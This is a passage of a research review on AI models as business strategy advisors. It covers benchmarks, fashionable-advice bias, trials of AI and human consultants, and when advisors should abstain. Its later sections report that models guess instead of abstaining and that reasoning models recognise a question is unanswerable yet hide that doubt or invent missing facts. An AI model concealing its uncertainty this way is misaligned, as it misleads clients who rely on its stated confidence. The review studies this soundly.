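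The choice of questions probably matters more than lenient marking. Patel and colleagues' cases supply the facts that a student needs, and nobody kept rewriting the questions to make a model fail. Lenient marking may also contribute, but when Arnal and colleagues tried an AI judge on their own questions, it gave every model a lower checklist score than the human markers did.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 met all of the instructors' criteria on only 49.6% of the questions. Patel and colleagues think partial credit is often a fairer measure for open-ended questions, since a good answer needn't mention everything. For a client, whether an incomplete answer is good enough depends on what it leaves out. A plan for the payroll company could cover nine points out of ten but omit the risk that customers who come through accountants will leave sooner.

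### Judging how bold to be

A recommendation can be complete and still be too timid or too reckless. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in the role of a company head who must move money between divisions. Each model received conflicting advice from four executives, such as a finance chief worried about cash and a marketing chief who saw an opportunity closing. A fixed set of rules then scored each plan on whether it obeyed the company's constraints, how well it reconciled the advice, whether it took account of earlier decisions, and whether the amount of money moved suited the situation.

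All five models scored highest on obeying the constraints (79 to 93) and lowest on judging how much to move (58 to 70). One common failure was choosing a cautious plan whenever the situation was unclear, which resembles the generic list of options in the payroll example.

Dai and colleagues also report that models that engage more with conflicting advice act less decisively, but the models' average scores don't show this trade-off. The two that best reconciled the advice, Gemma-4-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, also scored highest for boldness. The trade-off might appear within individual scenarios, but there were only 13, and each model tried each one once. The scores also depend on the researchers' view of how bold a company should be in each scenario.

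The study appeared in June 2026, but its models, which included Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small or old even then. EuroExec and BusinessCaseBench used stronger models, which newer versions have since replaced. The models a client would use now may not share the tested models' weak judgment about boldness.

### What current models do with real work

Hong, of the research group Epoch AI, tested six current models on tasks from the group's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. When marked by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

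Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round, in October 2026, tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgment. The models suggested promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

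When a model scores 65% or 82%, someone still has to find its mistakes, which can take as much skill as doing the task. The work left for a person may therefore be more than the remaining 35% or 18%. Epoch's tasks are those of a research group, and none is a strategic decision involving rivals and customers. The results support the view that models are weaker where nobody has defined the task, but they don't show how often models' strategic advice is wrong.

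The management scholar Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, calls it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He writes that it still falls well behind people in places, but no longer mainly through simple errors or made-up facts, and he thinks its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe than those of older models. This makes bad advice harder for the payroll company's managers to spot, since they can check a wrong figure more easily than a poor judgment about what matters.

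### Fashionable advice

One such weakness is a bias toward fashionable strategies. In March 2026, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina reported that models tend to recommend the same popular strategies to everyone, which they called "trendslop". According to *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026), they ran about 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In each simulation, the model had to choose between two strategies, such as using technology to replace workers or to assist them, or prioritizing long-term or short-term growth.

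The researchers expected the models' choices to vary if they were responding to the details of each situation. The seven models mostly chose the same side, and often still did when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons first. The researchers attributed this to the training text, in which words like "augmentation" have good associations and words like "commoditization" have bad ones. Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, compares the models to junior consultants who repeat what is popular.

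Similar answers aren't always bad. If investing for the long term really is better for nine companies in ten, a good advisor will recommend it nine times in ten, and every time if the question includes nothing that distinguishes one company from another. To test whether a model ignores the facts, researchers need to give it pairs of cases in which the facts clearly favor opposite choices and see whether its answer changes.

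An either-or question also rules out much of what makes advice useful, such as asking what the company wants, suggesting a third option or proposing a test. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both strategies. That could be a way of avoiding the choice, or it could be correct, since a company can automate its data entry and also give its support staff better tools. If the payroll company's managers asked, "Should we cut the price or launch nationally through accountants?", the best answer would be to do neither until they have run a trial in one city.

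The study is better evidence about a model's starting preferences than about the advice it gives to a client who supplies the facts. Those preferences still matter because many clients supply few facts. Managers can test for them by changing a fact that ought to reverse the advice and asking again in a new conversation. For example, they could tell the assistant in one conversation that restaurants choose payroll software on price alone, and in another that they choose whatever their accountant suggests. If the assistant recommends the same plan both times, it probably isn't using what they told it.

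The researchers don't advise against using models. Rogelberg reports that they think models can help generate alternatives and find blind spots, and that a manager who knows which way a model leans can argue against it and get a better answer.

### Advice that every rival can get

Even good advice may not help a company get ahead if its rivals receive it too. The management scholar Jay Barney explained the economics in *Strategic Factor Markets* (1986). To carry out a strategy, a company has to acquire resources such as staff, locations or partners. If its rivals expect the same profit from the same strategy, they will compete for those resources and push up prices until little profit is left.

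Suppose each customer an accountant refers is worth $1,000 to any payroll software company. If only one company has thought of paying accountants, it might pay $200 per referral and keep $800. If the leader and three other firms have received the same advice from the same assistant, they will outbid one another until the fee approaches $1,000 and the accountants get almost all of the benefit.

Barney thought a company could do better than this either by luck or by judging the value of a strategy more accurately than its rivals. He thought companies were more likely to gain this insight by studying their own skills and assets than by studying the market, because rivals can study the market too. All of the company's rivals can draw on an assistant's general knowledge of the payroll industry, but advice based on the company's cancellation emails and trial results is harder for them to get because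 they don't have that information.

Advice that rivals also receive can still be worth taking. If every other payroll company fixes the faults that make restaurants leave, the one that doesn't will lose customers, so following the advice protects the company even though it gives no lead. Rivals may also ignore the advice or carry it out badly.

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) say in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* that how much this matters depends on how good AI becomes. They think competitive advantage could still come from resources that rivals lack, come from constant innovation instead, or disappear.

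### Whether models can originate a strategy

A company could escape the bidding with a strategy that its rivals haven't thought of. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that a model can't be expected to supply one. They say a model learns from what people have already written, while an original strategist starts from a theory that most of the existing evidence seems to contradict. In their example, eminent scientists around 1900 had written that powered flight was impossible, and a model trained on their work would have given the same answer. The Wright brothers had a theory about which problems they needed to solve, and ran their own tests to solve them.

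*Mean Articulation Machines* gives a more technical reason. A model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, and it gives most of the probability to patterns that were common in its training text. The software that picks the word usually discards the least likely words. On this account, a model is excellent at summarizing what is widely known, but it filters out the rare combinations from which new ideas come. The paper concludes that models cannot currently make strategic or scientific breakthroughs because of how they are built.

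A plan that nobody has tried can be written entirely in common words, so this argument's point about rare words may not apply to rare ideas. A client can also ask for a hundred plans and throw away the obvious ones. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim had GPT-4 criticize a business school's plan to specialize in technology, and it produced 15 reasonable objections. They point out that a model faces almost no risk in arguing against a chief executive's favorite idea, because it has no boss.

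They also compared business plans written by a model with those of entrepreneurs at a start-up accelerator, and a model's evaluations of start-ups with those of investors. The models did about as well as the people in both studies. Felin and Holweg have a good reply to the first comparison. They argue that people who rate plans tend to reward those that seem plausible, and that a plan that contradicts accepted opinion seems implausible until it works. A model that can match a typical start-up's plan may therefore still be unable to originate a strategy.

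The claim about scientific breakthroughs has fared worse. Working with Claude, the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only restate what is common. A skeptic can answer that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check a proof, so a model can try many unlikely ideas and keep the one that works. A company can't try a thousand strategies, so it has to recognize the good one in advance.

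That version of the argument is stronger, because it concerns choosing among unusual ideas, not producing them. It isn't decisive, because the best models ranked Kickstarter projects more accurately than managers did, though people had already thought of those projects. Current models may also not look very far for new ideas unless someone makes them do so. In Epoch's November tests, Hong found that models reused existing ideas in research tasks and relied on their first attempts.

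The payroll company needs an idea that the leader can't or won't copy quickly, though it needn't be as original as powered flight. The managers may know something about this that the assistant doesn't. For example, if the leader pays its salespeople a commission on every restaurant they sign, the salespeople will resist any plan to pay accountants for the same restaurants. The managers could ask a former employee of the leader whether it pays such commissions.

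## What happens to businesses that take advice

Experts who grade a recommendation can judge how well reasoned and complete it is, but not whether a company that followed it would have earned more. The best way to find out is a randomized trial, which chooses at random which businesses receive the advice so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to it. There are few such trials of AI advisors and more of human ones.

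### An AI advisor for small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 Kenyan business owners recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The owners ran fast-food stalls, poultry farms, cybercafes and other small firms. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Nine in ten made a monthly profit of about $15 to $340.

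The researchers randomly gave 322 of the owners an AI advisor on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They instructed it to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, learn about the business, and offer three to five strategies that were easy to carry out. The other 318 owners received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Only one owner mentioned the guides when describing changes to the business, so this group shows roughly what happens without advice.

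All the owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys beforehand and four over the next two months. The researchers combined these figures into an index and measured the advisor's effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much results varied among owners without the advisor.

| Owners | Effect of the AI advisor | Change in revenue or profit | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | None detectable | 0.36 |
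| Below the median before the trial | −0.09 | About 8% lower | 0.007 |
| Above the median before the trial | +0.19 | About 15% higher | 0.07 |

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says only that the stronger businesses "may have benefited" by over 15%. That caution is right, because the evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. After correction for the number of tests, the *p*-values are 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. The evidence that the advisor affected the two groups differently is also fairly strong (*p* = 0.013), and the researchers planned that comparison before they saw the results.

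The advisor may still have helped overall, even though the study found no average effect. The data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, so the benefit could be as large as that of ordinary business training, as Otis and colleagues noted in an early draft. Because the owners reported their own figures, those who liked the advisor might have exaggerated their success, but that would not explain why the weaker businesses reported doing worse.

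### Same advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues found little sign that the owners of weaker businesses asked worse questions. More than four in five owners in each group used the advisor, and the typical owner sent it eight or nine messages. The researchers also trained a program to predict whether a business had been above or below the median. It did no better than chance, whether it used the owner's messages or the advisor's replies.

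The groups differed in what they did afterwards. Owners had received about two dozen suggestions on average and had to choose among them. When asked what they had changed, 41% of the weaker group without the advisor mentioned discounts or advertising. The advisor raised that share by about 12 percentage points. In the stronger group it had no clear effect on discounts or advertising, but owners who had it used about 20% more uncommon words in their answers, such as "detergent" and "headphones". The researchers take this as a sign that these owners made changes specific to their own businesses.

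*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives examples of changes that owners made. The owner of a cybercafe began renting out gaming accessories. A car-wash owner introduced a new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers. Another owner found a way to keep the power on during blackouts.

A discount is riskier than it sounds. A shop that buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 makes 20. If the shop cuts the price by 10%, it makes 10 on each sale and has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit.

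The study's appendix includes two long conversations. In one, a milk seller from the weaker group had raised prices because the supplier had, and was losing customers. The advisor listed five responses, and the seller asked to hear more about flexible pricing. The advisor then suggested bulk discounts, a loyalty program and buy-one-get-one-free offers, any of which could have reduced the margin the seller was trying to protect. Later it suggested selling cheese and yogurt, but the seller couldn't find a reliable supplier, and customers didn't like the new products.

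In ten replies, the advisor made about 50 suggestions and never asked what the seller earned, could afford to spend, or had heard from customers. It recommended starting with a small quantity and dropping products that fell short of expectations, but it didn't say what those expectations should be.

The other conversation was with a fast-food stall owner from the stronger group who had several competitors beside the same minibus station. The advisor suggested unusual dishes, a loyalty program and community events. The owner replied that new dishes would cost more to make and that higher prices would drive away low-income customers. The advisor then proposed cheap local ingredients, smaller portions and paper punch cards. The owner's objections had supplied the facts that the advisor should have asked for. The researchers chose these conversations as illustrations, and neither shows how much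 the business earned as a result.

The reason for the split is less certain than the split itself. In their early draft, Otis and colleagues thought the weaker owners had done worse because they asked for help with harder problems, but they dropped this explanation after analyzing the messages more closely. Their later account also comes from exploratory work on what owners wrote, and it can't fully separate how well owners chose ideas from how well they carried them out. A weaker business might pick the right suggestion but lack the money to carry it out properly.

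A general warning about bad advice doesn't help someone who can't tell which suggestions are bad. Before the owners started using the advisor, Otis and colleagues told them that it could be wrong, encouraged them to think carefully about which advice to use, and showed them how to describe their business in detail. The weaker businesses still lost money on average.

### Newer trials

Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and they might make fewer generic suggestions and ask more questions. But the Kenyan advisor had only the information a business owner typed, and a better model with the same information would still have to guess whether a shop could afford a discount.

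Trials that could settle this are under way. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, describes one with 332 small businesses in and around Kampala. In November 2025, half of them got a year's access to a model customized to help them understand their market and attract customers. The trial measures sales and profits and runs until the end of 2027. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* describes another trial, with 600 firms, that also examines whether an advisor encourages them to register officially.

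*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested advice about using AI, rather than advice from AI. In a trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups, some were shown how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. Those firms reportedly found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. The trial provides little evidence about whether an AI advisor's recommendations are good, but it does suggest that real examples can help when a company then works out for itself where they apply. As in Kenya, the top firms gained most, with the largest revenue increases at the 90th percentile and above.

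### Consultants who help carry out the advice

The best evidence on human advisors comes from studies in which consultants stayed long enough to put their recommendations into practice.

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomized trial with large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants from an international firm spent a month diagnosing problems in every plant. They then spent four months helping managers fix the problems in 14 plants, while six other plants got only the diagnosis. The consultants worked on 38 practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines before they broke down, and keeping track of spare parts and yarn.

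The plants that got the extra help increased their use of these practices by about 38 percentage points, compared with about 12 in the plants that got only the diagnosis. In the plants that got the extra help, productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and annual profit rose by an estimated $300,000 or more per plant. This directly compares hearing what is wrong with getting help to fix it, though it covers only 20 plants belonging to 17 firms.

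*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) followed up nine years after the experiment began. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Practices were often dropped because a manager had left or the directors had no time. The practices had also spread to other plants in the same firms, but hardly at all to other firms.

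Smaller businesses can benefit too. In *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018) randomly chose 150 of 432 Mexican firms and offered them a year of subsidized consulting, at four hours a week. Productivity and return on assets rose. Five years later, the firms offered consulting employed about 50% more people than the others, according to official records. That is a very large effect for about 200 hours of help, and with so few firms the true figure could be much lower.

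No one has run a trial like this with the ordinary customers of consulting firms. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) came closest, using Belgian tax and employment records that show which companies bought consulting and when. New clients typically spent about 3% of payroll on it. Compared with similar companies that hadn't hired consultants, their output per worker rose 3.6% over five years. They employed slightly fewer people, while revenue held steady or grew and average wages rose 2.7%.

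The Belgian companies chose when to hire consultants, so some of the gain could have come from whatever prompted them to hire, such as a new chief executive with her own plans. The researchers compared trends before and after the hiring, which accounts for lasting differences between companies but not for other changes that happened at the same time.

| | Kenya | India | Mexico | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
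| Advisor | AI assistant | Consultants | Consultants | Consultants |
| Help with carrying out advice | Written tips only | Four months in the plant | Four hours a week for a year | Varied |
| Randomized | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main result | No detectable average effect | Productivity up 17% in a year | About 50% more employees after five years | Output per worker up 3.6% over five years |

In Belgium, less productive companies gained more from consultants, the reverse of what happened in Kenya. This may be because a consultant can choose among the options on a weak manager's behalf and then help with the work, while the Kenyan owners had to do both alone. This explanation is a guess, because Belgian companies that can pay for consultants also differ from one-year-old Kenyan shops in many other ways.

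### Routine management and strategy

All the gains in the Indian trial came from routine management. The consultants didn't tell the mills to make a different product or enter a new market. In Mexico the practices that improved most were marketing, accounting and long-term planning. Planning might count as strategy, but the trial can't show how much of the growth came from it. The Belgian records show what companies paid consultants but not what advice they received. None of these studies shows that a consultant's choice of strategy makes a company more successful.

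The payroll company could do the equivalent of recording defects in a mill by recording why each restaurant cancels and fixing the most common cause. If that cut the monthly customer loss from 2% to 1.5%, the company would have about 3,070 customers after 36 months instead of 2,710. The gain would be worthwhile, and there is good evidence that advisors can help with this kind of work. But the company would still have only about a quarter as many customers as the leader. The managers asked how to win the market, and research on consulting provides little guidance on that question.

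In *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that the consulting industry does harm. They say consultancies sell an impression of expertise, lose little when their advice fails, and often have conflicts of interest. Their main criticism is that organizations that hand their thinking to consultants stop learning how to do it themselves, and so need consultants again.

Much of their evidence comes from cases of governments hiring consultants that were chosen because something went wrong. These cases show that consulting can fail badly, but not how often it does. In the Belgian results, revenue held up and wages rose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies usually get nothing for their money. The Indian results are mixed on whether clients stop learning. The plants lost half of the new practices, which suggests that much of the knowledge left with individual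 managers, but the firms also spread practices to plants where the consultants had never worked.

Neither study covers governments, and neither addresses the complaint that consultants don't bear the consequences of their mistakes. That complaint applies at least as much to an AI assistant, which would lose nothing if the payroll company lost $1.5 million on a national launch.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

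An advisor can also teach clients how to choose a strategy without choosing one for them. The management scholar Arnaldo Camuffo and his colleagues have tested this in several randomized trials.

For *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020) gave the founders of 116 Italian start-ups a course on getting feedback from the market. They taught half of them to treat their business as a scientist would treat a theory. These founders had to say why they thought customers would buy, turn their reasons into testable hypotheses, and run tests strict enough to disprove them. Over about a year, they earned more revenue than the other founders and were more likely to switch to a different idea.

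Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, combining four trials that covered 759 firms. Founders who had learned the method were more likely to abandon their idea. Those who kept going tended to make one or two major changes of direction, while founders in the comparison group more often made none or kept changing.

Abandoning an idea can save years, even if it looks like failure. Suppose a founder has enough money for 24 months, and each idea has a 20% chance of being good. If the founder needs 12 months to recognize a bad idea, there is time for two, and the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. If good tests cut that to six months, there is time for four, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% without the founder getting any better at having ideas.

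The calculation assumes that the tests never reject a good idea, but real tests sometimes do. Most young start-ups also earn little or nothing, so a few successes can account for much of a difference in average revenue. The evidence that the training changes decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence about its effect on revenue. Participants also learned the method as a whole, so the trials don't show whether the benefit came from stating the theory, breaking it into parts or testing those parts.

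Even so, these trials are the closest thing to evidence that help with strategy improves results. They support the advice that the payroll company run a test in one city and decide beforehand what result would end it.

### A guided assistant and a general chatbot

An AI assistant might be able to teach this method to far more people. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo and colleagues (2026) describe one they built, called Aristotle, which guides managers as they state and refine a theory of how their business will create value.

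They tested a simple version in December 2024 by asking 976 managers, recruited online, to plan a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. All of them watched a three-minute video about the method and wrote a plan alone. The researchers then randomly assigned them to revise it without AI, with the general model GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, which used the same model but passed each request either to a program that suggested theories or to one that explained and coached. Two experts rated every plan from 1 to 5 before and after the revision, without knowing who had used which tool.

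The table gives each assistant's effect compared with revising alone.

| | GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts' rating of the plan (points out of 5)** | | |
| All 976 managers | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| 184 with at least 10 years as managers | +0.20 | +0.42 |
| 113 with PhDs | +0.55 | +0.16 |
| **Managers' own estimate of success (percentage points)** | | |
| All 976 managers | +1.7 | +3.3 |
| 184 with at least 10 years as managers | +0.8 | +4.0 |
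| 113 with PhDs | +4.7 | +8.4 |

The general chatbot improved the plans slightly. Aristotle didn't improve them on average, though its users became more optimistic about their plans. Among the ratings, only the chatbot's 0.26 for all managers and Aristotle's 0.42 for experienced managers are statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Camuffo and colleagues conclude that a guided assistant suits experienced managers, who improved their plans "without confidence inflation". The managers' confidence did rise, by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, but the researchers may mean that it rose along with the quality of the plans. It is also too early to recommend Aristotle over a chatbot for such managers. The difference between 0.42 and 0.20 could easily be due to chance among 184 people, and it is one of several subgroup results.

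How people used the assistants may explain some of the pattern. They sent 2.1 messages on average, and 39% sent just one. With Aristotle, experienced managers more often asked for criticism and refinements, while people with PhDs more often handed over the whole task. The fast-food owner in Kenya had argued with the advisor much as the experienced managers did.

The experiment was a hard test for Aristotle. The managers without AI had also learned the method from the video, and the version of Aristotle they were compared with had three of the full system's ten parts. The missing parts included those for defining the problem and running experiments. The founder trials suggest that testing matters a great deal because it persuades people to drop bad ideas, but nobody in this experiment could test anything. The outcome was also a rating of a plan, not the performance of a business, and GPT-4o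 is now an old model. A trial of the complete method with a current model and real companies would be more informative.

### Advice that a client can carry out

The Kenyan advisor gave people lists and left them to choose, which worked badly for the owners who most needed help. An advisor could instead find out what the client can afford, put its suggestions in order, and describe the early signs that a suggestion is failing. No trial has tested these changes together, but each one either addresses a problem seen in Kenya or draws on something that worked elsewhere.

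To fit advice to a client's means, the advisor has to ask about money, staff time and skills before recommending anything that uses them. It should also ask how large a loss the client could survive. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* points out that businesses in emerging markets often have less to fall back on after a mistake. A discount that a supermarket could try for a month might use up a milk seller's savings. In their article for managers, Otis and his colleagues suggest giving the AI a company's accounts and other business data, and having it warn users about tactics that destroy margins. A warning based on the user's own figures ("at this price you'd have to sell twice as much") is more useful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

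An advisor that ranks its suggestions supplies some of the judgment that the weaker owners lacked. Models may be quite good at this, since the best of them ranked Kickstarter projects more accurately than managers did. But a single recommendation could hold back stronger clients, since the stronger owners in Kenya did well by finding the unusual idea in a long list. The advisor can put one action first and explain why, then list the others and say when each would be better.

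For the payroll company, which may have only two or three people free for new projects, the advice might read:

> I'd start by calling the last 100 restaurants that cancelled, which two people can do in a week. If one fault in the software explains many of the cancellations, I'd fix it before starting the trial with accountants, or you'll lose many of the customers they send you. I'd leave the price alone for now. Once the fix is out, I'd count cancellations for three months. If there are 126 or more, the fix hasn't done enough, and I'd look for another cause.

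At the present loss rate, the company would lose about 144 customers in three months. If the fix cut the rate to 1.5%, it would lose about 108. The test is whether it loses fewer than 126, which is halfway between the two. A useless fix would have only about a 6% chance of passing. After one month, the halfway point would be 42 cancellations, and a useless fix would have about a 17% chance of coming in below it. The managers should therefore not conclude from the first month's figures that the fix has worked or that it has failed.

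An early warning is only useful if someone acts on it. The Indian mills let good practices lapse when managers left or directors were busy, and a company can just as easily forget to check its early-warning number. The advisor should ask the managers to name one person to check it and set a date for the check.

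## Admitting limits without refusing to help

Advice to the payroll company contains many claims. Some are arithmetic, some are guesses, and some concern things the advisor knows nothing about. The advisor can assert each claim, qualify it, or abstain, which means declining to answer because it doesn't know.

### When an answer is worth giving

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for this choice in tests of AI models. Each question would state the penalty for mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses.

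Let *p* be the model's chance of being right. Its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, or *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above the threshold.

With *t* = 0.75, a mistake loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) At 80% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should respond "I don't know."

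The rule also works in reverse. If a mistake does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*). If *L* is 9, the advisor should be 90% sure before it answers.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of AI models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". That is the same as setting *t* to 0. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, and abstaining earns none, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining.

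*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column of the table shows what each model would score per 100 questions if it lost 1 point for each wrong answer.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
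| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although more than three quarters of its responses were wrong. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower on accuracy before because it declined to answer some questions.

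Grading like this can also make developers reject a method that reduces mistakes. The researchers had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude the method made the model worse.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its scoring guide may rank an admission of ignorance below an answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they have a reason to prefer the version that guesses. But Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different grading rules, so their experiments don't show how much of the guessing comes from the tests.

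### Applying the rule to single claims

A strategy isn't simply right or wrong, since a good plan can fail because of a recession and a bad one can succeed because the market leader makes a mistake. Even if an advisor could grade a whole plan, a rule of answering only above a set confidence level would give poor results. Suppose a plan contains ten independent claims, the advisor is 90% sure of each, and one false claim would make the whole plan wrong. The chance that the plan is right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An advisor with a 75% threshold would have to withhold the whole plan, even though each claim passes easily.

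An advisor that isn't sure enough of a claim can often make a less specific one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". In the payroll example, the advisor thinks that if the accounting firms sign, their referrals have a 40% chance of quadrupling the number of new customers and a 30% chance of doubling it. It can therefore be 70% sure that the number will at least double if the firms sign, which is enough for a threshold of 50% but not for one of 75%.

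The advisor could also give the client the probability. This is often better than choosing between an assertion and silence, because the client may need less confidence to act than the advisor needs to make an assertion. A national launch would gain the company $2.18 million if new customers quadrupled, and lose it an average of $0.82 million if they didn't. The cost of being wrong is 0.82/2.18 = 0.38 times the gain from being right, so the threshold is 0.38/1.38, or about 27%. At 40%, launching is better than doing nothing, even though the advisor would be wrong to say that new customers "will" quadruple. (A trial in one city is better still.)

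The payroll company's questions call for different treatment.

| Question | What the advisor has to go on | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Where will growth stop at today's rates? | The company's own figures | Assert that it will stop at 3,000 customers |
| Will the accounting firms sign? | A base rate and a draft contract | Give a probability of about 70% |
| Why do restaurants cancel? | Nothing about these restaurants | Abstain, and say how to find out |
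| Would the regulator let the company buy a rival? | The statute, but not how officials apply it | Abstain, and suggest a competition lawyer |
| Is growth worth a lower profit? | Nothing that could settle it | Explain the trade-off and leave the choice to the owners |

### What models know about their own limits

The rule works only if the advisor knows roughly how likely it is to be right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have a definite answer and on more than 35,000 that don't. Some of the latter left out a key fact, such as a dog's weight when its owner wanted to know how much of a drug to give it. Others assumed something false, or concerned events after the model's training or things that nobody knows.

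Their broad definition of abstention included any answer that expressed uncertainty, or that addressed part of the question and identified what couldn't be settled. A good reply to the payroll company would meet that definition, so the test is a better guide to strategic advice than its name suggests.

The models recognized nearly all the unanswerable questions in one set but almost none in a set of medical questions. Larger versions of the same model did hardly any better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning hurt performance. Two models with this training abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they came from. When the researchers deleted the facts needed to solve a math problem, the reasoning models often made up replacements.

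These models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can recognize internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so. Su and Cardie found that most models could identify ambiguous questions but rarely asked about the ambiguity. A client may therefore get a more candid answer by asking directly which parts of a plan the assistant doubts. In AbstentionBench, an instruction describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them much more likely to abstain when they shouldn't.

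The AbstentionBench models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the AI judge that marked them agreed with people only 88% of the time. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the newer Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA questions, telling each model the penalty for a mistake before it answered. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With a penalty of 3, fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right, so all four scored below the zero they would have earned by saying "I don't know" every time.

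### Asking a model how sure it is

A client can also ask for a confidence figure with each answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. A randomly chosen right answer would have a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time for DeepSeek and about 94% for Claude. Both models therefore separated right answers from wrong ones very well, but these percentages are imprecise because DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Claude only eight.

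The confidence figures also depended on how the researchers asked for them. They kept the answers the same and reworded the request, for example by asking for the chance that an answer was wrong instead of right. This moved the confidence figures for between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 80%. If an advisor asserts claims at 81% and qualifies them at 79%, a change of wording could therefore change how it presents the same claim.

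A model's agreement with itself is also weak evidence that its answer is correct. When Meyer and colleagues had each model answer every question three more times, DeepSeek repeated four of its nine mistakes every time, and Claude repeated two of its eight. Asking an assistant repeatedly whether accountants influence restaurants' choice of payroll software may only show that its answer is consistent.

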